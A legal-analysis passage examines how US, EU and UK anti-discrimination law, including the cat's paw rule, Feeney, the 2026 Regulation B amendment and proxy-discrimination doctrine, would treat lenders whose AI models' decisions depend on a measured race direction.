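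The measurement is more useful alongside evidence of what people did. Suppose a manager told the model to look for "social credibility" in applicants' names, as Tripathy and Buckmann did in their experiment, and claimed that this was about financial responsibility. An auditor could test whether the instruction makes the model's decisions depend more on the race direction. If it does, the manager's explanation would be harder to believe, particularly if the manager had tried several wordings and kept the one with the largest racial gap. The manager's choices would still be the main evidence of motive, and the test would help show their effect.

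### The model as a biased subordinate

A loan officer who follows a model's recommendation is in some ways like a manager who trusts a prejudiced colleague. Lawyers call the rule for such colleagues the "cat's paw" theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. In the case that established it, a hospital executive fired a technician who was also a military reservist, relying on complaints from supervisors who resented his service. Stoel Rives' *"Cat's Paw" Bias Liability Theory Shows Claws in Supreme Court Ruling* quotes a description of his reserve duty as "a waste of taxpayers' money". The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for the technician in 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*.

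Under the rule in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, quoted by Sigda, an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends to bring about the adverse decision, and proximately causes it, meaning that the supervisor's act is a sufficiently direct cause. An applicant in Case A would put the model in the supervisor's place and argue that the loan officer's decision was discriminatory because race lowered the model's recommendation and the officer relied on it, even though the officer had no discriminatory motive.

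The supervisors in *Staub* were hostile and wanted the technician to lose his job. Mondaq's *How to Avoid Cat's Paw Discrimination Claims* quotes Justice Scalia's explanation that the employer is at fault because "one of its agents" acted on discriminatory hostility. A race direction is evidence that decisions depend on race, but not of hostility or a wish to harm anyone. If courts dropped the hostility and intent requirements for models, they would be creating a new rule rather than applying *Staub*.

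Agency law, which makes companies liable for people who act on their behalf, is a partial answer. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* notes that at least one federal court has held that the vendor of a hiring system can be liable on this basis. However, the agent in that case was the vendor, not its software. The claims that Kim and Eisler say the court allowed were also for disparate impact, which does not require intent.

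The comparison works much better when a prejudiced person stands behind the model. If a supervisor at a lender deliberately trained a racial bias into the model, intending the lender to turn down Black applicants, the facts would closely resemble *Staub*, with the altered model in the role of the false complaint. An internal test could link the supervisor's alteration to particular denials. (*Staub* left open whether the rule also covers co-workers who aren't supervisors, which would matter if the culprit were a junior engineer.)

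*Staub* is also relevant to lenders who say that a human checks every decision. Troutman Pepper's *After "Cat's Paw" Case, Employers May Still Land On Their Feet* reports that the Court rejected Justice Alito's view that employers should be protected whenever they investigate before deciding. The same reasoning suggests that a human check doesn't automatically remove the model's influence. An auditor can measure how much of that influence the check removes. If loan officers reversed only one of the 60 race-dependent denials in Case A, the check made almost no difference.

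### A lender that has read the audit

The lender in Case A is in a weaker position once it has the auditor's report. If it keeps using the model, an applicant can argue that it has now chosen to turn people down because they are Black. The Office of Legal Counsel's insistence on a "conscious factor" would be less of an obstacle to that argument, because someone at the lender would have thought about race.

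The main authority against this argument is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for many public jobs when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The legislature must have known how this would affect women, but the Supreme Court upheld the law. The Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a course of action at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts also apply its definition of intent to claims under anti-discrimination statutes.

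*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* applies similar reasoning to a résumé-screening tool that Amazon built but did not use. In 2015, Amazon discovered that the tool was penalising women. According to the chapter, an employee's noticing that such a tool chose more men would not make an accidental bias intentional under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

There is a good reply to this, based on the kind of evidence that internal tests provide. The Massachusetts legislature knew that a preference for veterans would mostly exclude women. It did not know that officials were rejecting women because they were women, and officials were not doing so, since the preference also disadvantaged men who had never served. A lender that knows only that its model approves 30% of white applicants and 22% of Black applicants is in much the same position as the legislature.

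A lender with a sound removal report knows that at least 60 of every 1,000 Black applicants would have got loans if the model had not responded to their race. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court observed that burning down a neighbour's house is arson even if the aim is to improve the view. Likewise, knowingly denying loans because of race would be intentional discrimination even if the lender regretted it and kept the model only because it was profitable.

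In a disparate-treatment case, a concept-sensitivity test is probably most useful for showing that a lender who knew of a disparity also knew its cause, which approval rates alone can't show. A court might still reject the argument. If it agreed with Banks and colleagues that the model doesn't classify anyone by race, it could describe the lender as knowingly keeping a neutral model with unequal effects, which *Feeney* allows.

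The Justice Department tried a broad theory of intent in 2022, when it accused Meta of having "intentionally discriminated" by designing and using algorithms that delivered housing advertisements. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* describes how these algorithms had disproportionately shown advertisements for majority-Black areas to Black users. Meta quickly agreed to adjust the system, so the case did little to clarify what the government would have had to prove.

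General knowledge that AI models contain stereotypes is much weaker evidence of motive. The Stanford AI Lab's guide suggests that if a company knows a pretrained model contains stereotypes and builds a hiring tool on it without safeguards, the stereotypes can serve as direct evidence of motive. It compares such a company to an employer that ignores discrimination by its own staff. But thousands of papers describe stereotypes in language models. If knowing about them were enough to prove motive, almost every company that used such a model would have a discriminatory motive, including the lender in Case B, whose model approves both groups equally.

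The timing and quality of the report matter too. A report that arrives in June is poor evidence of what the lender intended in March. If the auditor used one race direction and no controls, the lender could honestly conclude that the direction stood for poverty. The controls therefore do two jobs, since they make the finding more likely to be true and make it harder for the lender to say that it had reason to doubt it. (Changing the model in response has legal risks of its own after *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about an employer that discarded a promotion exam because of its racial results.)

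### The three lenders

In Case A, applicants whose decisions change when the concept is removed have the strongest evidence of causation. To challenge denials made before the audit, they would still need to persuade a court either that the model is an express racial classification or that but-for causation is enough to establish intent. Both arguments are respectable but would probably fail before the current Supreme Court.

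Applicants denied after the audit could also cite the lender's knowledge of its findings. If another 1,000 Black people applied the following year and the lender kept the same model, about 60 or more of them might have such a claim. They would have a reasonable chance of winning if the audit was sound and the lender had understood it. The other Black applicants would have much weaker claims, since the model either approved them or would have denied them even with the race direction removed. Removing the direction lowers white applicants' approval rate from 30% to 29%, but this would not by itself give them a claim, since the direction was helping them on balance.

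Case B involves no adverse action. The but-for test depends on how the lender would have treated an applicant of a different race, but strong steering produces a comparison with a letter that no applicant of any race would send. Even the broader reading of section 1981 wouldn't support a claim, because a hurdle that appears only when an auditor steers the model is not part of anyone's application process.

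Equal approval rates don't completely protect the lender. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court described an employer that fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. The employer treats men and women equally as groups but has discriminated against both Hannah and Bob. Suppose that moving every letter in Case B to the midpoint between the groups reversed the denials of 15 Black and 15 white applicants, and turned 15 approvals in each group into denials. The approval rates would not change, but the 30 applicants whose denials were reversed could argue that the race direction caused those denials. They would still have to prove intent and rule out the possibility that any edit of that size changes as many decisions. Without a result of this kind, the sensitivity found by steering gives nobody grounds for a claim.

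In Case C, every denied applicant suffered an adverse action, but there is no evidence that race caused any of the denials. The lender could cite the unchanged gap after removal in response to an accusation, but this is weak evidence. If an applicant could show that changing only the racial cues in her letter changed the decision, she would have evidence of causation but would then face the same problem of intent as in Case A.

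If no such evidence turned up, she would do better with a disparate-impact claim, which is about effects. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and Banks and colleagues note that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act allows these claims. She would have to trace the eight-point gap to a specific policy, and the lender could then try to justify that policy. Kim and Eisler argue that disparate-impact claims suit algorithms particularly well, because a court can judge the results without knowing what happens inside the model.

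## Proxy discrimination and the intent requirement

In Case C, the model approves fewer Black applicants, perhaps because it marks letters down for the neighbourhoods and schools they mention. Many people would call this proxy discrimination. Whether the term applies matters because federal lending rules still forbid some kinds of proxy discrimination. But writers use the term for several different things, and a concept-sensitivity test is evidence for only some of them.

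### What makes a feature a proxy

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared earlier definitions of proxy discrimination and broke them into parts. One part is capacity, which is how accurately a feature reveals the protected attribute. A zip code has high capacity for race where neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Another is use, which is how much the feature influences the decision. Some definitions also depend on whether a model uses the zip code because it reveals race or for an unrelated reason.

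Some writers count a feature as a proxy if it merely has the capacity to reveal a protected trait. Tschantz quotes Cathy O'Neil, a critic of commercial algorithms, who says a zip code is "of course" a proxy for race in a segregated society. By that standard, all three lenders' models use proxies because the letters often reveal race, and a human loan officer who read the letters would be using proxies too. Tschantz warns that this capacity is so common that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature of being a proxy.

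Other definitions also require that the decision-maker use the feature, or use it because it can predict the protected attribute. The philosopher and law professor Deborah Hellman studies the reverse situation, in which a decision-maker uses the protected attribute to predict something else, as the pension fund in *Manhart* used sex to predict how long people would live. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" has no single clear definition and covers several related concerns. An expert who tells a court that a model "uses a proxy for race" should therefore say which meaning of the term the evidence supports.

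### Searching a model for proxies

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the most exact definition. It treats a model as a program made of smaller steps. The model uses a proxy if the result of one of those steps is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the program's output. A person then has to judge whether that use is acceptable, since a lender, for example, might have a sufficient business reason for it. The paper also notes that American law has not treated hairstyle as a proxy for race, even where the two are highly correlated. Many states have since banned discrimination based on hairstyles associated with race, so the same measurement could now lead to a different verdict.

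One of their examples shows why the search has to go inside the program. Suppose a bank considers 100 people from each of four zip codes. Two of the zip codes are entirely white and two are entirely Black. In each, half the people are keen to borrow and half are reluctant. The bank offers loans to the keen people in the white zip codes and to the reluctant people in the Black ones.

The program offers loans to 100 white people and 100 Black people, so comparing offer rates shows no disparity. But one step in the program classifies each zip code as white or Black. This classification predicts race perfectly, and reversing it would reverse every decision. The white people who get offers are keen to borrow, while the Black people who get them are reluctant. If 80% of keen people and 10% of reluctant people accept their offers, 80 white people and 10 Black people end up with loans.

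Suppose a bank offers loans to everyone in one white and one Black zip code because both are suburbs. Zip code determines every decision and reveals race perfectly, but Datta and colleagues find no proxy use here, because the decisions depend only on whether a zip code is a suburb, which is unrelated to race. They also require the association to work in both directions, so the result of a step in the model must predict race and race must predict that result. Without this requirement, almost every model would count as using a proxy for race, because its inputs taken together usually reveal race.

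One way to measure a two-way association is to divide the information that two variables share by the total information in both. The result is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for a perfect match. In the example, sorting by suburb scores 0, sorting by full zip code scores 0.5, and sorting into white and Black areas scores 1.

Real associations are weaker. Suppose that in Case A, 900 of the 1,000 Black applicants' letters but only 100 of the 1,000 white applicants' letters fall on the "Black" side of the race direction's midpoint. The direction classifies 90% of applicants correctly but has an association score of only 0.36. Removing it changes at least 70 of the 2,000 decisions, or 3.5%. Whether this counts as proxy use depends on the thresholds for association and influence. An auditor who required an influence of 5% might clear the model.

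Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on what a program computes, not how, can meet a set of natural requirements. Their own definition therefore depends on the steps as the programmer wrote them. Two programs that make the same decision about every applicant can get different results under this definition, which would be awkward in court because nobody would be better or worse off under one program than the other.

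The method suits programs such as decision trees, whose steps an auditor can list. An auditor can't list a language model's steps this way, so a concept direction is best treated as a guess to test about one intermediate result. If the guess fails, as in Case C, the model may still contain a proxy that the auditor didn't think to look for.

### Why the feature predicts default

The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination by the source of a feature's predictive power. As Tschantz presents their definition, a proxy is discriminatory when its link to the protected attribute leads to its use.

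Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to people who shop at a certain chain of stores. Of the lender's past borrowers, 80% of those who shopped there were Black, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that 12% of Black borrowers and 8% of white borrowers defaulted, and that within each race the chain's customers defaulted at the same rate as other borrowers. The overall default rate would then be 11.2% for customers and 8.8% for everyone else. Shopping at the chain would predict default only because it correlates with race, so Prince and Schwarcz would call its use proxy discrimination.

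The same two default rates could have a different cause. The chain might sell furniture on expensive credit, leaving its customers with debts that make them more likely to default whatever their race. If customers of both races defaulted at 11.2% and other borrowers of both races at 8.8%, shopping at the chain would be as good an indicator of race as before, and the model might use it in the same way. But its predictive power would come from the debts, so the model's use of it would fall outside Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination.

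No test of the finished model can distinguish these explanations, because the difference is in the repayment records. A mortgage lender usually records its borrowers' race, so it could compare default rates between the chain's customers and other borrowers of the same race. An auditor with the training data could also reweight it so that the chain's customers were no more likely to be Black than other borrowers, then retrain the model. If the new model ignored the chain, the old one had probably learned to use it because of its link to race.

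Even that experiment explains only what the training process did. It doesn't show why someone at the lender decided to collect shopping data.

| Question | What a concept-sensitivity test can show | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How well does a feature reveal race? | How closely the direction matches applicants' recorded race, but not which words in the letters reveal it | The letters themselves, compared with recorded race |
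| Does the model use it? | How many decisions change after removal | Swaps of the relevant words; controls for what the direction represents |
| Does it predict default because it reveals race? | Nothing | Repayment records by race; retraining |
| Why did a person choose it? | Nothing | Emails, testimony and the alternatives the lender rejected |

### What American courts have said about proxies

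American courts have mostly cared about the last of these questions. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old employee a few weeks before he would have qualified for a pension, which depended on years of service. Older workers tend to have longer service, but the Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not, by itself, age discrimination. Age and years of service are "analytically distinct", so an employer can consider one while ignoring the other. (Firing him for that reason could still break a separate law that protects pensions.)

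The Court left open a proxy claim where "the employer may suppose a correlation between the two factors and act accordingly". An employer that targeted people close to a pension because it assumed they were old could be liable. This resembles Prince and Schwarcz's definition, except that a person has to assume the correlation.

*Hazen Paper* gives the lender in Case C a good defence. If its model responds to neighbourhoods because of house prices, its decisions are based on something distinct from race. Case A is harder, because the model appears to respond to race itself. But even in Case A, nobody at the lender assumed any correlation or acted on one.

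In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a Hawaii law that allowed only descendants of people who had lived on the islands in 1778 to vote for the trustees of a state agency. The state argued that the law was about ancestry, but the Court replied, "Ancestry can be a proxy for race. It is that proxy here." The Court reasoned that a classification can be racial even if it leaves out some members of the race. Besides the law's text, it relied on evidence of what the drafters meant, including that they had replaced the word "races" with "peoples" and had said the change affected only the wording.

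Federal appeals courts have often asked how closely a proxy fits the protected group. In *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), the Seventh Circuit gave the example of an employer using grey hair as a proxy for age. A few young people have grey hair, but the fit is close enough that the employer is discriminating by age. In *Schmitt v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan of Washington* (2020), patients with hearing disabilities challenged an insurer that excluded most treatment for hearing loss. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the exclusion fit disability closely enough to make an inference of discrimination plausible. It found that the complaint alleged too few facts but allowed the patients to amend it.

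*Pacific Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013) probably contains the most helpful language for the applicants in Case A. The Ninth Circuit wrote that some neutral criteria are so closely associated with a group that using them is "constructively" open discrimination against it. If the race direction matches race closely and changes decisions, a court could apply that description to the model. However, the city in that case had restricted group homes, and there was plenty of evidence that it wanted to close homes for people recovering from addiction.

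When a person chooses a criterion that matches a protected group almost perfectly, the close fit is useful evidence of intent, because that person has usually noticed the match. But when a model learned the component in training, even a perfect association score would provide very little evidence of the lender's motives.

### The 2026 amendment to Regulation B

For almost fifty years, credit regulators could find discrimination without proving motive. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred since 1977 to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed this reference and took effect on 21 July 2026. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

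The official commentary preserves a narrow form of proxy discrimination. It says the Act prohibits neutral practices only if neutral criteria "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone has "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. A person must therefore have intended the difference in treatment. Capacity and use, in Tschantz's terms, are not enough, and neither is the fact that training selected a feature because of its link to race, which would meet Prince and Schwarcz's definition.

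Another part of the commentary may help lenders that use models. The CFPB kept an older statement that credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid disparate treatment, but deleted the accompanying warning that neutral factors could fail the effects test. The statement concerns statistically validated scoring systems, and a language model that reads letters may not qualify as one. The generalisation can also fail because a system can apply the same calculation to everyone and still respond to race, as in Case A.

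The CFPB left open whether statistical imbalances alone can establish disparate treatment, which matters a good deal for concept-sensitivity tests. Industry groups had asked it to declare that they cannot, but it declined, saying courts are best placed to decide what evidence is enough to start a case. A court can therefore give a removal result some weight, though it would still have to find intent.

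### A proxy that nobody designed

The word "designed" almost certainly doesn't cover the lender in Case A. Training adjusted the model's parameters to reduce its errors, and the race direction emerged because it helped do that. An optimisation process has no intention of disadvantaging anyone, even if one could describe its results as designed. The engineers intended only to predict defaults.

The amended rule would cover the bank that sorted zip codes into white and Black if a programmer had added that step to keep Black people from getting loans. It wouldn't matter that both races received 100 offers, because the rule now depends on intent. An internal test could find the step, and the programmer's emails might show its purpose. The rule therefore suits deliberate, well-hidden discrimination better than the accidental kind that models are more likely to produce.

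The word "applied" is more promising for the applicants in Case A, because the lender applies its model to every letter. If the lender keeps using the model after reading a sound removal report, an applicant could argue that it now applies the proxy intentionally.

Two remarks in the CFPB's explanation of the rule support that argument. Under the Act, courts setting punitive damages must consider how far a violation was "intentional". Opponents of the rule argued that this wording implies some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that the wording might simply refer to degrees of intentional conduct, such as "purposeful" and "knowing". It added that even reckless disregard for the law is "a form of intentional behavior". If knowing conduct is intentional, a lender that knowingly keeps turning people down because of their race seems to be discriminating intentionally.

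The lender would answer that these remarks concern a different provision, and that acting "with the intention of" disadvantaging people means aiming to do so. *Feeney*'s distinction between "because of" and "in spite of" supports this reading, which also fits the words of the commentary more naturally. But the applicants' argument is reasonable, and it is stronger because half of it comes from the CFPB. An applicant would probably have to bring the case, since the CFPB seems unlikely to do so under its current leadership.

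The argument wouldn't apply to Case C, where the lender knows only about an unequal effect, or to Case B, where the auditor hasn't identified anyone the model disadvantages.

If knowledge creates liability, lenders have a reason not to run the test. They may also worry about acting on the results. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges the rule, cites comments from a banking association and the US Chamber of Commerce as evidence that lenders may stop looking for and correcting policies with unequal effects, for fear that the CFPB would treat the corrections as disparate treatment. The remark about recklessness might limit deliberate ignorance, because a lender that had good reason to suspect its model and refused to check would have more trouble claiming innocence than one that had never thought about it.

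### Challenges to the rule

The Alliance sued in a federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026, together with a community lending group and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test for discrimination. SolasAI's software tests credit models, including machine-learning models, for bias. Both companies report losing work as lenders adjust to the rule. This is some evidence that lenders had been paying for audits because of disparate-impact liability, though both companies have a financial interest in restoring that liability.

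The plaintiffs argue that automated models can "bake in" past discrimination without anyone intending it, and that the rule will therefore lead to more discrimination in lending. The CFPB answers that the ban on disparate treatment still covers proxies and pretexts, and that disparate-impact liability might burden AI developers and so make it harder to use models to expand access to credit. The first point does not help an applicant in Case C, or one in Case A before the audit. The second is possible, but the plaintiffs point out that the CFPB gave no examples of policies that the old rule had deterred. They also cite a comment in which an industry group that includes the AI lender Upstart described disparate-impact liability as part of a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination".

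The court will probably spend more time on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. The plaintiffs note that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in employment law. They also note that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB responds that the Supreme Court looks for language about the effects of an action, such as "otherwise adversely affect", and that the Act contains none.

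The hardest precedent for the CFPB is the 2015 decision that confirmed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. One of the provisions it covered, on real-estate transactions such as mortgages, also contains no language about effects. The CFPB distinguishes that provision because the same section exempts property appraisers, which would be unnecessary if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but the Supreme Court barely explained its conclusion about the provision, so it is hard to say how much it relied on the exemption.

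The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule remains in force while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the two sides will finish filing written arguments on 12 January 2027, and the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. In Rouzer's announcement of that suit, Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center warns that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products".

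Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so the CFPB's rule probably matters most for credit cards, car loans and small-business loans. If the lender in Case A made car loans, the people it turned down before the audit could ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or look for a state law that still covers unequal effects. Otherwise, they would have to show that someone intended what the model did.

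## Direct discrimination in European Union and United Kingdom law

If the lender in Case A operated in Dublin or London, the people it turned down before the audit would not have to show that anyone intended what the model did. The EU's equality directives define direct discrimination by comparing the claimant's treatment with how another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 has a very similar definition, which remained in force after the country left the EU. Kelly-Lyth (2025) notes in *Algorithmic discrimination* that the European concept also covers implicit bias, while whether disparate treatment does is contested.

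The words "would be" allow a claimant to compare herself with an imaginary person, so she doesn't have to find a white applicant with the same income and debts. According to *Counterfactual fairness*, an Italian judge cited such a rule in a case about a food-delivery company's system for ranking its riders. Re-running a model with the race direction removed is a fairly natural way to make such a comparison, provided the direction really represents race.

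A lender that discriminates directly also has very few defences. The main exceptions are for genuine occupational requirements and for some differences in treatment based on age. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings on EU law bind national courts, decided that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims. So the lender in Case A could not defend its model by showing that the race direction makes its predictions more accurate. If a court classed the discrimination as indirect, the lender could still win by showing that the model was an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

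### A criterion tied to the attribute

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, by Weerts, Kelly-Lyth, Binns and Adams-Prassl, is the most detailed attempt to apply this law to models. It proposes a test with two conditions. A claimant has to show that the model contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute, and that the model applied it in a way that caused her to be treated less favourably. These conditions are versions of Tschantz's capacity and use, but an inextricable link is much more demanding than a correlation. The test describes the clearest kind of claim, so a model that does not meet both conditions may still discriminate directly in some other way.

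Judges have mostly recognised inextricable links by intuition. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant. The Court of Justice held that this was sex discrimination, even though no men had applied. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of pensionable age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so when Mr and Mrs James were both 61, he had to pay and she did not. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the council, even though it only wanted to help pensioners.

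British courts have since turned *James* into a strict test, under which the criterion must correspond exactly to the attribute. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute, but it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The council's policy did not disadvantage men of 40 or 70, but the only people who lost out because of the different pension ages were men.

The Court of Justice has accepted a looser match between a rule and a protected characteristic than the British test requires. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. But it added that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Under the British test, that claim would fail, because someone wearing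 an enormous political badge would break the same rule for no religious reason.

*Jyske Finans* (2017) is closer to the three lenders' business. A Danish finance company asked a car buyer for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but did not ask his partner, who was born in Denmark. The Court of Justice found no direct discrimination based on ethnic origin. It reasoned that ethnic origin depends on many factors and that a country cannot be presumed to have only one ethnic group.

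Weerts and colleagues suggest that a but-for question explains most of these results. Mr James would have reached pensionable age but for his sex, and a Muslim woman could say that she would not wear a headscarf but for her religion. They conclude that courts require a deterministic link for direct discrimination but only a statistical one for indirect discrimination, though they acknowledge that no court has put the rule this way. Their reading also fits *WABE* better than a percentage would, because a known religious requirement persuaded the Court, not a count of who wears large signs.

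### What an overall score can hide

An auditor who looks for links by computing one score per variable can easily miss them. Weerts and colleagues show this with the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 United States census. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The variable most closely associated with sex was a person's relationship to the householder, with a score of only 0.271. The counts look very different:

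| Relationship to householder | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |

"Husband" and "wife" reveal sex almost perfectly, but 55% of the people belong to the other four categories, which reveal much less and lower the score. Weerts and colleagues describe the score as running from 0 to 1, but its maximum for sex in this dataset, calculated from the counts, is about 0.64. The variable therefore removes about 43% of the uncertainty about sex, not the 27% that a 0-to-1 scale would imply.

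If a model used "husband" or "wife" as a criterion, a court would almost certainly accept that the criterion is inextricably linked to sex, because the words are defined by sex. It would be less likely to accept a perfect match in the data that does not follow from a definition. For example, all 23 people in the dataset who were born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but *Jyske Finans* makes country of birth a weak basis for a claim. The sample is also so small that finding no exceptions is consistent with a true exception rate as high as 12%.

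A direction that predicts race only moderately well overall might be almost perfect at its far end, where every letter mentions a historically Black church and comes from a Black applicant. The link to the protected characteristic only has to hold for a subgroup, as it did for men aged 60 to 64 in *James*, so an auditor should check which applicants fall in each range of the direction as well as its overall accuracy. But an auditor who tries enough cut-off points will find some group without exceptions by chance, and should confirm the result on new letters.

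### Whether a learned direction is a criterion

Pregnancy and pensionable age are criteria that anyone can state and check, whereas a race direction is a list of several thousand numbers that an auditor estimated from example texts. A lender could reasonably object that it never adopted such a criterion and that the auditor constructed it afterwards.

The best reply is that the model applies an unwritten rule, because it calculates a quantity from every letter and this quantity changes who gets a loan. Weerts and colleagues also expect courts to accept at least some "complex proxies", which are combinations of variables linked to an attribute only when taken together. In their example, a boys' school begins to admit girls, so attendance alone no longer reveals a person's sex, but attendance combined with being above a certain age does. A race direction may combine neighbourhood, school, employer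 and church in a similar way. It remains unclear how complicated a combination courts will accept, and a race direction consists of thousands of numbers, while the school example combines only two facts.

The reasoning in *Jyske Finans* might help the applicants here. The finance company won because it had relied on a single fact, which cannot by itself determine someone's ethnic origin. A model that combines many clues to ethnic origin comes closer to what the Court said would be needed.

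Even if a direction can be a criterion, one that is 90% accurate would fail the British test. In the earlier example, with 1,000 applicants of each race, 90% of the people on the "Black" side of the midpoint were Black. With 1,000 Black and 9,000 white applicants, that side would have 900 of each, so only half would be Black. The British test requires this share to be 100% among the people who lose out. A single white applicant whose letter the model marked down because it seemed to come from a Black applicant would break the correspondence.

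EU law is less settled. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) quotes the legal scholars Gerards and Xenidis, who point out that the Court of Justice has not decided whether the overlap between a criterion and a protected characteristic must be nearly 100%, or whether 90% or 80% would be enough. A direction with 90% accuracy and no explanation of why the letters are linked to race would probably fail, because in each successful case a law, biology or a religious duty explained the link. Accuracy may therefore matter less than identifying the clues involved.

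An auditor can use the test more modestly, to find the words that move a letter furthest along the race direction, and then check whether changing those words changes the decision. If the model lowers the score of anyone who mentions a women's college, the applicant can describe that criterion in court without mentioning vectors. Kelly-Lyth argues that giving a lower score for a girls' school than for a boys' school would be direct discrimination. Words would rarely be linked as closely to race, since a few white people attend historically Black colleges.

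### How much influence is enough

The attribute doesn't have to be the only reason for the treatment, or even the main one. Weerts and colleagues think the threshold is best stated as whether the attribute had a "significant influence" on the outcome. This can be easier to meet than but-for causation. The race direction lowered the job candidate Brown's score from 40 to 30, but she needed 50 and would have been rejected anyway. Still, a poorer score can itself be less favourable treatment, and losing ten points out of 40 is a large reduction. She would have a plausible claim in Europe, though a weaker one than Adams, who would have got the job without the ten-point reduction.

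In other situations, but-for causation is not enough. A British tribunal considered a woman whose manager dismissed her after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had not been a woman. She lost because the reason for the dismissal was the end of the relationship, and her sex was only part of the background. A lender's argument that race was only background would fit Case A badly, because removing the race direction changes the score while the wording of the letter stays the same. If the direction does stand for race, race is part of the calculation itself.

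### Unconscious bias in people and models

A claimant can also win without identifying a criterion, by showing that the protected attribute affected how the decision-maker thought. In the *JFS* case (2009), about admissions to a Jewish school in London, Lord Mance distinguished between decisions made on an "inherently racial" ground and those made for a "subjectively racial" reason. People can act for a subjectively racial reason without realising it.

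The leading case is *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), in which an applicant who had previously complained of race discrimination was turned down after an interview. XpertHR's *Race discrimination* reports that the House of Lords held it was enough that his complaints had subconsciously influenced the interviewers and had significantly affected the outcome. His claim was for victimisation (punishing someone for making a complaint), but Lord Nicholls applied the same reasoning to race itself. In a passage quoted in *Bias may not be intentional*, he wrote that an employer may "genuinely believe" that race had nothing to do with a rejection, but a tribunal may properly conclude that it was the reason. Kelly-Lyth notes that the Court of Justice has been less explicit about unconscious bias, though its decisions suggest the same approach.

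The race direction in Case A closely resembles this kind of bias. The lender sincerely believes that its model assesses finances, and nobody chose to count race, but race still lowers people's scores. The evidence is arguably better than in a human case, because a tribunal has to infer an interviewer's unconscious reasons from their words and actions, while an auditor can intervene on the model and see the decision change.

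Weerts and colleagues nevertheless do not pursue this route. Judges have assessed unconscious bias in people on the facts of each case, and have not produced a test that anyone could apply to a machine. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), by Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, goes further and argues that lawyers are wrong to treat algorithmic bias almost entirely as indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of a model that learns to prefer a group's traits because biased people favoured that group in the past. In her view, this is equivalent to implicit bias and must count as direct discrimination.

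Her argument depends on where the model learned the association, which a concept-sensitivity test doesn't reveal. If the lender trained the model on loan officers' past decisions, it may have learned their prejudices, and the comparison with *Nagarajan* is strong. If the lender trained it on repayment records, there may have been no human prejudice for it to learn. The case would then be closer to *Test-Achats*, where insurers used sex because it predicted claims. That would still be direct discrimination if race itself affected the score, but the applicant would be relying on the use of race rather than on inherited bias. Either way, the training data would be important evidence, of a kind that tribunals can't inspect when the decision-maker is a person.

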